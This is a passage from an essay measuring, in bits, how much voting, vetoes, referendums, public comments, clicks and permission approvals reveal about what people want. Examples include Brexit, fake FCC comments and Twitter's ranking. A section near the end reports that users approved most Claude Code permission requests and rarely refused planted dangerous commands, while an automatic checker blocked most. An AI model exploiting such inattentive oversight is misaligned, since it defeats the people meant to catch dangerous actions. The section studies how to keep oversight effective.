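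A change in the rules gives stronger evidence than a comparison of districts in one year. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending, in cash terms, if a vote failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. California changed its rules in the other direction by lowering the share of votes a district needs to borrow for school buildings. According to *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* (2022), districts responded by proposing larger taxes, which won less support, but voter-approved spending doubled.

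Some setters propose less than the most voters would accept. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) studied 544 school districts in New York State and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) also found that large districts in Oregon used low fallback budgets to win budgets above the median voter's preference.

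### Who narrows the field

Agenda setting also matters in elections. Picking one leader from 134 million people takes 27 bits, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A contest between two candidates supplies at most one of those bits. The other 26 come from whoever reduced 134 million people to two, including lawmakers who decide who may stand, party members, donors and the candidates themselves. If party members choose a nominee from eight contenders, they supply up to 3 bits, and more than 20 still come from whatever determined the eight.

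This sum exaggerates the gatekeepers' power, because most of the 26 bits rule out people who don't want the job or whom hardly anyone would support. A fairer count starts with the people voters would seriously consider. If there are five and the parties put two of them on the ballot, the parties supply 1.3 bits and the voters supply one.

Voters could supply all 27 bits in 27 votes if each vote split the remaining candidates in half, as in Ashby's four-minute search for one atom in the universe. If they could only accept or reject one name at a time, they would need 67 million votes on average, or about 184,000 years at one vote a day. Each of those votes would supply about 0.0000002 bits.

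A veto over single proposals narrows the options slowly. When voters reject a school budget, the superintendent learns that they found it too high, or perhaps too low, but not what budget they would have preferred. The agenda setter, who writes the questions, decides how fast voters can narrow the options and has no reason to choose questions that lead quickly to their favourite.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

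The voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model never uses her veto, and an observer who knew both sides' preferences would learn nothing from her vote. But if she lost the veto, the policy would move from 2 to 3. Her preferences affect the policy through the setter's forecast of how she would vote. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of influence the rule of anticipated reactions.

The American president's veto works largely in this way. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, reports that presidents vetoed 434 bills between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of those that Congress passed. If every bill had a 2% chance of a veto, the president's decision on each would carry about 0.14 bits. For very important bills under divided government, when the opposing party controls at least part of Congress, the rate was as high as 20%, or 0.72 bits per decision. The Congressional Research Service's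 *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* notes that eight of 45 presidents never used the veto, but that the power gives a president some influence over legislation even when it is not formally used.

Cameron argues that Congress often writes bills to avoid a veto, and that vetoes occur when it misjudges what the president will accept or when both sides gamble on whether Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote. Sometimes the opposition also sends the president a popular bill, hoping he will veto it and lose support. Vetoes may therefore become more common because Congress has become worse at predicting the president or more eager to embarrass him, even if his influence has not grown.

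Bills that Congress passes again after a veto provide the clearest evidence of the veto's effect. Cameron found that these bills commonly moved towards the president's position, and adambrown.info's *Cameron*, a set of notes on his book, gives the share with some concession as 80%. Concessions also often followed a threat alone. The veto's influence is much harder to measure when a president neither uses nor threatens it, because every president has had the power.

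Swiss cantons allow such a comparison because only some of them require a referendum on large spending items. Feld and Matsusaka found that between 1980 and 1998, cantons with a mandatory referendum on items above 2.5 million francs spent 19% less per head than the others. Feld and Matsusaka controlled for other influences on spending, but thrifty cantons may be more likely to adopt the rule.

Vetoes also differ greatly in importance, though each is a single refusal. In June 1947 President Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, which reshaped American labour relations, and a week later he vetoed a bill for the relief of the guardian of a minor called Hunter Hoagland. Congress overrode the first veto, but Cameron writes that it played an important part in the 1948 election. The second stood, but it mattered to hardly anyone outside the Hoagland case.

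A veto can do more than protect a floor if its holder also controls the status quo. In 2008 Congress passed a bill to ban waterboarding, which the CIA had used on terrorism suspects at the president's direction. George W. Bush vetoed the bill, and Congress failed to override him, so the practice remained available. The fallback was a policy the president had chosen himself. Usually the person with the veto has less control. Cameron and McCarty (2004) describe veto bargaining as one of the most common forms of political bargaining, and one of their examples is an official who writes the only alternative to current policy, which a superior can then accept or reject.

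### Close elections

Voters can also change who makes the proposals. Economists measure how much this affects policy by comparing places where a party narrowly won with places where it narrowly lost. Luck can decide a very close election, so the two groups should be alike in other respects, and later differences in policy should come from who won.

David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler (2004) applied this method to the US House of Representatives in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* They used a score from 0 to 100 that measures how often a member votes for liberal positions. Democrats who had narrowly won scored nearly 50 points higher than Republicans who had narrowly won, so a handful of votes made a large difference to how a seat's member voted. They found almost no sign that candidates moved towards the other party's position in districts where that party was stronger. Voters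 could choose between two positions but had little influence on what those positions were.

Fernando Ferreira and Joseph Gyourko (2009) found the opposite for American mayors in *Do Political Parties Matter?* Whether a Democrat or a Republican narrowly won made no difference to the size of city government, how it divided its spending, or crime rates. They suggest that people in one city tend to want similar things, which gives candidates of both parties a reason to offer moderate policies. If so, who won made little difference because voters' wishes had already shaped both platforms, much as a president's wishes shape a bill before he signs it. But it could equally be that neither candidate was able to do what voters wanted, so comparing the winners can't show on its own how much influence voters have.

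In a referendum on spending, the effect of a yes also depends on the question. Wisconsin requires school districts that want to exceed a spending cap to ask voters separately about running costs and buildings. Baron's *School Spending and Student Outcomes* compared districts where these votes narrowly passed with districts where they narrowly failed. A yes to either question carried the same number of bits, but extra money for running costs raised test scores, reduced dropout rates and sent more pupils on to further study, while extra money for buildings had little effect.

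### The Brexit referendum

In June 2016, 52% of those who voted in a British referendum chose to leave the European Union. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2025 the decision had reduced GDP by 6% to 8%, investment by 12% to 13%, and employment and productivity by 3% to 4% each. These estimates combine national data with a survey of firms. MercoPress' *Tenth anniversary of Brexit, UK GDP per head cost of 8%* (2026) reports a professor's estimate that the loss was 8% of GDP per head in 2025.

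Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, considers such estimates too high. He argues that comparisons with other rich countries are misleading if they include the United States, which had cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and an AI boom. He also doubts the estimated shortfall in jobs, because British unemployment has averaged little more than 4% since 2016 and few people were available to work. Springford and Spisak (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, concede that the effect is hard to separate from those of the pandemic and the energy shock, but think its direction is clear. They cite an older official estimate that potential productivity will be about 4% lower in the long run. In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, even 4% would be £120 billion a year.

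The referendum didn't settle what leaving meant, so it didn't settle how large the effect would be. *Dissonant Referendum Design* points out that Remain stood for a single, legally clear policy, while Leave was vague. Outside the EU, Britain could have been in the single market like Norway, in a customs union with the EU like Turkey, in both or in neither. Choosing among these four takes up to 2 bits, and the ballot could supply at most 1. The choice mattered, since Springford and Spisak estimate that Brexit has cut exports to the EU by about 12% and imports from it by about 16%, and that most of the loss came from leaving the single market.

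Before the vote, the government promised to "give effect to the electorate's decision". LSE's *Britain voted merely to leave the EU* (2016) asked what that meant when the ballot had offered a single word, and noted that governments don't always follow referendum results. In 1955, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left, but their government later moved traffic to the right.

Nearly three years after the Brexit referendum, Parliament still hadn't agreed on a form of Brexit. On 27 March 2019 MPs voted on eight options, and none won a majority (UK Parliament, *What's next for Brexit?*, 2019). A customs union came closest, with 264 votes for and 272 against (The Conversation, *Brexit indicative votes*). Five days later MPs voted on four options and again rejected them all (UK Parliament, *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes*, 2019). Boris Johnson's government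 won a large majority that December and took the country out of both the single market and the customs union.

Voters may have expressed more than the ballot paper recorded. Full Fact's *What was promised about the customs union before the referendum?* found that leading figures in both campaigns often said that Brexit meant leaving the single market, although Leave campaigners hardly mentioned the customs union. Many Leave voters may therefore have expected to leave the single market, as the UK eventually did. The 2019 general election also gave voters a say on Johnson's plan, but they had to use the same vote to choose a government for everything else.

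In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the referendum protected voters less than a veto would have. A veto keeps the outcome from leaving voters worse off than the status quo only if they can compare the status quo with a specific proposal. Suppose a voter's ideal policy is 1, but she can vote only on whether policy should move up from 0. She votes yes, hoping for 1, and the setter then chooses 3, which she would have rejected. A second referendum on the final terms, one of the options MPs considered in 2019, would have given voters a veto over them.

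Ten years after the Brexit referendum, politicians were still debating whether to seek a customs union, return to the single market or rejoin the EU. The Centre for European Reform's *The cost of Brexit, ten years on* estimates that a customs union would recover little of the lost trade.

### Pressure and information

In *Participation in America* (1972), the American political scientists Sidney Verba and Norman Nie distinguished the pressure that a political act puts on leaders from the information it gives them about what people want. This distinction helps describe what the referendum did well and badly. Voting exerts strong pressure, because leaders who lose enough votes lose their jobs, but it conveys little information. A citizen who writes to an official about a personal problem conveys precise information but exerts little pressure. Neighbours who organise to get a safer road crossing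 may exert pressure and convey precise information.

Bits measure the information in a message but not the pressure it puts on the person who receives it. By Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, a 300-word letter to an MP holds nearly 2,000 bits, while a vote for one of two candidates holds at most one. Yet the MP can ignore the letter with almost no consequence. The 2016 referendum on EU membership gave MPs hardly any information about how to leave, but it put so much pressure on them that most voted to begin leaving, though most had campaigned to stay.

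Pressure can also lead officials to look for information elsewhere. A superintendent who must win a budget vote has good reason to find out what voters will accept, through meetings, surveys or past results. But an official who wants the largest possible budget needs to know only the highest figure that half the voters will approve, not the figure they would like best.

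## High-volume input that says little about what people want

Websites and ministries receive clicks, viewing time, form letters and taps on "accept" by the million, far faster than people cast votes. This input can reveal little about what people want, because they make mistakes, act on impulses they regret and approve whatever appears on the screen. Some of it also comes from software or hired campaigns.

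### Answers that are often wrong

Suppose a city asks residents whether a proposed bus route would shorten their journey to work, and 30% of the answers are wrong because people misread the map. If the route would shorten the journey for half the residents, each answer carries 0.12 bits about that resident's journey, which is one bit minus the entropy of a 70–30 split. If that share is higher or lower than half, each answer carries less. A million answers take up a million bits of storage but hold at most about 120,000 bits about journeys.

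The data processing inequality implies that the city can't recover the rest by analysing each answer more cleverly, and careless handling loses more. If a clerk then misfiles three answers in ten, only 58% end up in the right place, and the 0.12 bits shrink to less than 0.02.

Sorting errors of roughly this size occur in practice. An official review received over 50,000 responses before the British government decided to abolish the water regulator Ofwat, and an AI tool called Consult sorted them by theme. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, this took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. If each response had one correct theme and the groups rarely made the same mistake, each group was right about 74%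 of the time, since 0.74² is about 0.55. Some of the disagreement probably came from responses that fitted several themes, so the true error rate may be lower.

Asking more people can make up for errors, because each answer adds a new observation. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how quickly a majority becomes reliable when people err independently.

| Independent answers, each 70% likely to be right | Chance that the majority is right |
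|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 21 | 97% |
| 101 | over 99.99% |

Pooling many noisy answers works only if they all concern the same fact, such as whether a bridge will be congested. It doesn't work for finding out what one resident wants, because the neighbours may want something else. A video service with a billion noisy clicks can measure average taste very precisely, but to learn what one viewer wants, it has only that viewer's clicks and its own guesses based on people who seem similar.

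The mistakes also have to be independent, and they aren't if the same misprinted map misleads everyone. Impulse causes shared mistakes like these, so a platform can't remove them by collecting more clicks.

### Impulse and the length of a visit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, though the guest would rather the host took it away. Online platforms are in the host's position, because they see what people watch but rarely learn whether people are glad they watched it. In the paper's model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

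A user in the model looks at one item after another. Part of the user's mind, called system 1, reacts on impulse, while system 2 considers whether the time is well spent. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's judgement as what the user really wants. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to the user on average and takes time the user could have spent on something else worth W. After each item the interest continues with probability q, so it lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average.

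When the interest ends, the user doesn't necessarily leave. Each item tempts system 1 to look at the next one with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, and the user can leave only after an item that fails to tempt. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items that are worth nothing to the user and still cost W each. The expected length of a visit, T, and the expected benefit to the user, S, are therefore

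T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If v is 2 and W is 1, each wanted item adds one unit of benefit and each unwanted item takes one away. The platform records the total number of items, but the user's benefit is the number of wanted items minus the number of unwanted ones.

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
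| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

The last two rows show visits of the same length, but one user gains nineteen times as much as the other. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell whether a change has made its content better or just harder to stop using.

If p keeps rising in the first four rows, the user's benefit falls to zero when visits reach 20 items. Beyond that, the user foresees that a visit won't be worthwhile and stops coming, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to quitting "cold turkey". The platform's figures would rise steadily and then drop to zero without warning.

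In this model, opening the app is more informative than scrolling, because system 2 decides whether to visit and takes system 1's weakness into account. A visit shows that the user expects to gain something but not how much, since the users in the last two rows would both visit.

Longer visits can also mean that users benefit more. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, moreish content is also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, and interest still lasts 10 items. The user's benefit grows from 10 to nearly 15 as visits lengthen from 10 items to about 12, then shrinks to zero as they lengthen to about 30. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only up to about 12 items.

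The model is theoretical, and it assumes that people's reflective preferences are their real ones, which has long been disputed. Someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and regrets it at bedtime may have spent the hour well. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. These results fit the idea that much social media use brings little benefit, but they don't show which clicks people regret.

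### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what a platform showed people with what they said they wanted to see. Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes. The company's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than when it put the newest posts first.

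In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online site for paid tasks. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Each person then rated all the posts in random order, and one question was whether they wanted to see posts like that one on Twitter.

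Overall, people rated the algorithm's posts 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones. If the ratings followed bell curves, a post the algorithm chose would beat one of the newest about 52 times in 100. People rated the political posts it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political posts, so its choice would win only about 45 times in 100. Clicks and lingering therefore predicted satisfaction only slightly overall, and for political posts they predicted lower satisfaction.

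Milli and colleagues compared the algorithm's posts with the newest posts from the accounts people had chosen to follow. The algorithm's political posts were 0.75 standard deviations angrier. After reading the algorithm's posts, people felt worse about the political side they opposed. People's choices of whom to follow can't explain the difference, because the comparison posts came from the accounts they had chosen.

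Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted by picking the ten posts each person had rated highest out of about twenty. These posts were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by people on the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts by choosing the less hostile one, the feed contained much less hostility and favoured the reader's own side no more than the other feeds did. Signals other than engagement can therefore improve a ranking, at least in a simulation.

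The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and twenty posts are far fewer than a platform can choose from. People may also tell a survey what they think they ought to want. In another study that Milli and colleagues cite, changes to the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months, so the effects on feelings may be brief. The gap between time spent and stated wishes doesn't depend on whether those feelings last.

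Platforms usually have ratings for only a few posts, and Milli and colleagues describe ways to make the most of them. One is to count passive behaviour such as lingering only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. Another is to judge recommendations by whether people return to the site later. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, returning is closer to the decision to visit than to the urge to see one more item.

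### Using what one would rather abolish

Even a carefully made choice is misleading when it is treated as the answer to a different question. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied how college students valued TikTok and Instagram, using experiments in which the students' answers had financial consequences. The students benefited from both platforms by economists' usual measure, which is what a product is worth to one person while everyone else's use stays the same.

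The standard method leaves out the harm that a popular product does to people who don't use it. Someone who leaves a social network while their friends stay may miss invitations and jokes, a loss that exists only because the network does. When Bursztyn and colleagues accounted for this harm, the value of both platforms became negative. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

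A hypothetical student values a world without an app at £0, one where she and her friends all use it at −£10, and one where her friends use it but she doesn't at −£50. She would need to be paid £40 to quit alone, but she would pay £10 to abolish the app. She opens it every day, and so does a classmate who loves it. If everyone opens the app whether or not they are glad it exists, even billions of visits carry no information about whether it should exist. Similarly, Oregon voters passed a school budget they thought too high because the alternative was closing the schools.

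Purchases are usually better evidence than clicks because they cost money. Someone who pays £30 for a coat shows that she would rather have it than anything else she could buy with £30, and the price gives her a reason to stop and think. Firms can also learn how much people want something by seeing how many still buy it when the price rises, whereas a click takes about the same effort whatever a person clicks on. This supports the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* that consumers steer the economy by choosing what to buy.

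But purchases have the same weakness as app use. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people may buy luxury brands partly because not owning them lowers their standing with others. A buyer may prefer that nobody had a luxury handbag, but can't express that preference by choosing whether to buy one. The students' answers were informative because a wrong answer could cost them money and because the researchers asked about a world without the platform, which people can't choose in an app store.

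### Letters that nobody wrote

A regulator that counts messages has to assume that each one came from a person who meant it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

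Of the 22 million comments the FCC received on net neutrality, about 8.5 million came from a secret campaign by the largest broadband companies, and about 7.7 million apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The companies' comments supported repealing the net neutrality rules, and the student's opposed it. Internet providers had paid firms called lead generators more than $4 million to gather support, but investigators found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud (Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021)).

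Suppose an official picks one of the 22 million comments at random to find out which side the person named on it supports. About 18% of the comments are genuine. If the rest match the named person's real view half the time by chance, the comment is right 59% of the time and carries 0.024 bits about that view. If the official could tell which comments were genuine, those 18% would carry one bit each, an average of 0.18 bits across all comments. Checking who sent each comment therefore makes the average comment more than seven times as informative. The check adds information from outside the comments, so this gain is consistent with the data processing inequality.

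A large total doesn't solve the problem either, because fake comments don't cancel out the way random errors do. The fakes against repeal outnumbered those in favour by about 800,000. If the four million genuine comments had favoured repeal by 55% to 45%, a lead of 400,000, the total would still have shown a majority against it.

The law invites people to send federal agencies "data, views, or arguments", which agencies must consider but are not supposed to count like votes. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. The FCC received 30.6 million of them, mostly in the net neutrality proceeding. Unusually, the FCC cited individual comments in its decision, and an earlier researcher had traced only about 1,200 links between comments and the FCC's responses. Spangher and colleagues' software found about 9 times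 that many more, including replies to groups of commenters whom the FCC hadn't named. The links still number only in the thousands, compared with 25 million comments in that proceeding by their count.

Copies of a form letter add few arguments. A 300-word letter holds nearly 2,000 bits, and recording the number of copies, from zero to a million, takes at most another 20. Counting a million copies separately would give nearly 2 billion bits, although they all repeat the same text. For this reason, Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments before extracting people's claims.

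The count itself can matter if real people chose to send the letter, since it shows how many cared enough to do so. Sponsors of the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill to help agencies handle mass and computer-generated comments, call mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process". If software sends the copies, the 20 bits measure only how much someone was willing to spend.

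### A vote on gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters to encourage a move to electric ones. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Board members usually see only a handful of comments on an item, but they had received more than 20,000 emails against these rules. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. A public affairs consultant had hired CiviClick.

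It is unclear whether AI wrote the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denies the company used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. There is better evidence that some of the people named on the emails didn't send them. The district's staff contacted 172 of those people and five replied, of whom two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted.

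Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the people who replied were typical, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If half were false, 10,000 people still wanted the rules to fail. That is far more than usually write to the board, but a tiny part of 17 million.

Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) reports that board members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes, and that one who voted no said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". The consultant claimed the emails had made a "massive difference", though he had an interest in saying so. Board members had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about the cost. One more vote for the rules would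 have tied the board, so a small effect could have decided the outcome, but nobody can show that the emails changed a vote.

Fake letters can also backfire. In Forsyth County, North Carolina, commissioners received hundreds of near-identical emails supporting a gas pipeline. E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* reports that when two commissioners replied, constituents said they hadn't sent the messages. One commissioner thought the campaign had hurt its own cause.

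AI-written comments were still uncommon in some proceedings in 2026. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that an AI model wrote from the institute's data, covers 144 comments in two FCC proceedings. Detection software classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-written. Most of the 144 comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, whose influence depends on their arguments. According to the post, AI is more likely to appear where campaigners use volume to imitate public support.

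Comments written with AI's help raise a different problem. Suppose someone types "oppose the rule on heaters" into a chatbot and sends the 500-word letter that comes back. By the data processing inequality, the letter can't contain more information about that person's wishes than what they typed and what the chatbot already knew about them. Everything else in it, such as the choice of argument, comes from the model. A regulator who reads 10,000 such letters may learn how many people oppose the rule, but the reasons in the letters will mostly be the model's.

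AI models' reasons differ from people's. Spangher and colleagues asked AI models how proposed rules should change and compared the replies with real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched what people had said. The models made broad criticisms, without the citations and personal experience that people offered. Most models agreed most with government commenters, matching up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, matching as little as 26%. Instructing a model to write as a particular kind of person didn't remove the skew. If union members let a model choose their arguments, those arguments may shift away from what unions usually say.

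### Approving almost everything

People also send input that is their own but has little thought behind it. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, used to ask by default for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A yes-or-no answer that is yes 93% of the time carries at most 0.37 bits on average.

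By August 2026 the rate was 97%, which lowers the ceiling to 0.19 bits (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Answers reach this ceiling only if every request has the same chance of approval. If users always approve one half of the requests and approve the other half 94% of the time, the overall rate is still 97%, but the average answer carries only 0.16 bits.

Anthropic tested how attentive people are when they approve permission requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for replacing the permission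 requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user might.

Suppose one request in a hundred is to run a dangerous command, and users refuse 13.6% of those requests and 3% of the others. The entropy of their answers is about 0.2 bits, but each answer carries only about 0.0015 bits about whether the command is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse exactly the dangerous commands, and each answer would carry 0.08 bits about the danger. The perfect reviewer's answers would therefore have less than half the entropy of the users' answers but more than fifty times as much information about whether a command is dangerous.

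A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users are careless. If an agent nearly always proposes what the user wants, a careful user will nearly always approve, and a rare but considered refusal can be very valuable. To find out whether users read the requests, someone has to plant a bad one, as Anthropic did, or check what happened after the approvals.

Users are more attentive when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan for a whole piece of work. They reject 39% of these plans, so each answer carries up to 0.96 bits, five times the ceiling for a single command. A developer may not know whether one line of code is safe, but usually knows whether a plan describes the program they wanted. Some plans are probably also worse than the typical command, which would raise the rejection rate even if users were no more attentive.

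Many users had stopped answering the small questions. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Like setting the thermostat in Ashby's example, writing such a rule is a single choice that covers thousands of later cases. But the thermostat's owner chose the bath temperature he wanted, while these users chose only to stop the questions.

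### Signs of an informative input

An input carries information about a wish only if someone with a different wish would probably have sent something else. Suppose that half of a website's visitors mind being tracked and half don't. If 97% of the first group and 99% of the second tap "accept", each tap carries about 0.004 bits about whether the visitor minds. If the site instead asks plainly whether it may track them, on a page that works equally well whatever the answer, and 20% of the first group and 80% of the second say yes, each answer carries 0.28 bits, about seventy times as much. The answer still doesn't show why a visitor minds, since people with different goals often make the same choice.

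Detailed, specific comments do better than mass mailings by this standard, because another person would have written something different. They can also give a regulator new wording for a rule, which another copy of a form letter can't. Spangher and colleagues found that about 30% of commenters on federal rules brought specialised knowledge, and that people usually addressed specific provisions. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to and partly agreed with another 11%. When a comment dealt with a provision that the agency later added to the rule, the agency used the commenter's wording 26% of the time. For provisions it changed, the figure was 11%. AI models made these matches, and shared wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. The researchers could link only about 18% of all comments to an agency response.

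A detailed letter used to be good evidence that its writer cared, because few people would otherwise spend an evening writing about heater regulations. An AI model can now produce one in seconds, so a regulator can no longer infer from a letter's length or detail that anyone cares much about the subject. The sender's identity and own knowledge therefore matter more. The air district in Los Angeles is considering a secure portal for comments, which would help to show that a real person sent each one, but not whether that person had read it.

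## A few considered answers or a wider channel

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes democracy as a communication technology with a bandwidth and a delay. By Tang's count, a referendum carries one bit from each citizen, a mayoral election with four plausible candidates carries two, and a choice among eight candidates carries three. Tang argues that if citizens make that last choice only once every four years, the state is like an internet connection with a fast download and almost no upload. Someone who votes at that rate for 60 years sends 45 bits, which a typist would produce in under five seconds.

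Tang worries about the delay as much as the volume. Epidemics, online scams and computer viruses spread in days, so a government that takes new instructions every four years can't keep up. But much of the extra input Tang wants describes what is happening rather than what people wish. A citizen who reports a new kind of scam acts as a sensor, like a thermometer in the caretaker's hall. To convey people's wishes, Tang proposes "continuous democracy". Examples on SayIt, a site that holds transcripts of Tang's talks, include online petitions and participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget.

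In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), the American security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a similar complaint about ballots and restaurant menus. Diners want many different things and chefs can cook many different things, but a menu limits them to a few dozen standard dishes. Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins call such arrangements "lossy bottlenecks", "lossy" being an engineering term for a channel that loses information. Schneier imagines a phone that knows its owner's views and votes for them on many issues, large and small.

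A ballot doesn't record why a voter prefers something or what she would give up to get it, whereas friends planning a holiday settle such things in a short conversation. In *Democracy on Mars 3*, Collins proposes that AI systems could hold conversations like that with millions of people. The systems might advise voters on how to fill in a ballot, or they might represent voters, negotiate with one another and write the policy. The second design would also take away the agenda setter's power, because nobody would have to choose which options to print.

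Some of Schneier's readers objected that kitchens keep menus short because of stock, staff and time, and that better information about diners wouldn't change this. The objection applies to governments too. A country can have only one defence policy, however fully its citizens describe the one they want. If ministers can carry out only 16 policies, everything citizens send them ends in a 4-bit choice. Richer input can still improve that choice, and it can lead to a seventeenth policy nobody had thought of.

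### Polis and the dial

Polis, an online consultation tool, is the best-known attempt at a wider channel. Participants write short statements about an issue, and other participants mark each one "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The software then groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that win support in every group. Each mark carries up to about 1.58 bits, so someone who votes on 50 statements sends up to 79 bits, compared with at most one bit in a yes-or-no referendum.

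Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult people about Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. In a transcript published by Tang's government office, PDIS, Tang says that referendums and petitions have an "insufficient bitrate" to convey a full solution. Tang also says the consultation showed that Uber, taxi drivers and passengers generally agreed on most issues. A referendum on banning Uber could not have revealed this, since it would have recorded only the point on which people were divided. The participants also helped set the agenda by writing the statements themselves.

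This is weak evidence for the wider channel in general. Tang championed the method, and people can agree on most statements while still disagreeing about the one that matters most. The account also doesn't compare Polis with a cheaper method, such as a day's discussion among 30 people chosen by lot.

In the early 1970s the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed a system with a wide channel for production data and a very narrow one for citizens' feelings. Salvador Allende's government in Chile had nationalised much of the country's industry and hired Beer to help manage it. Telex machines sent production figures from the factories to Santiago, where a computer program checked them for abnormal values. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) also describes Beer's plan to give citizens a dial they could turn anywhere between complete dissatisfaction and complete satisfaction.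 Officials and the public would see the combined reading, for example during a political broadcast. Beer's team had made only prototypes of the dial when the military coup of 1973 ended the project.

If people can tell eleven positions apart, each reading of Beer's dial carries at most 3.5 bits. People set the dial without being asked a question, so nobody can slant the question or limit the answers. But an official who sees the reading fall during a speech on food prices can't tell whether people dislike the policy, the prices or the speaker. Like pain, a low reading can show that something is wrong but not how to fix it. A dial in every home could also show a government which homes were unhappy with it.

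### A million questions and a hundred answers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a method he calls distilled human judgement to address the shortage of human attention. People would supply perhaps a few hundred well-considered bits, and AI systems would extend those judgements to a very large number of decisions. He described the method in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, published on his website in February 2025.

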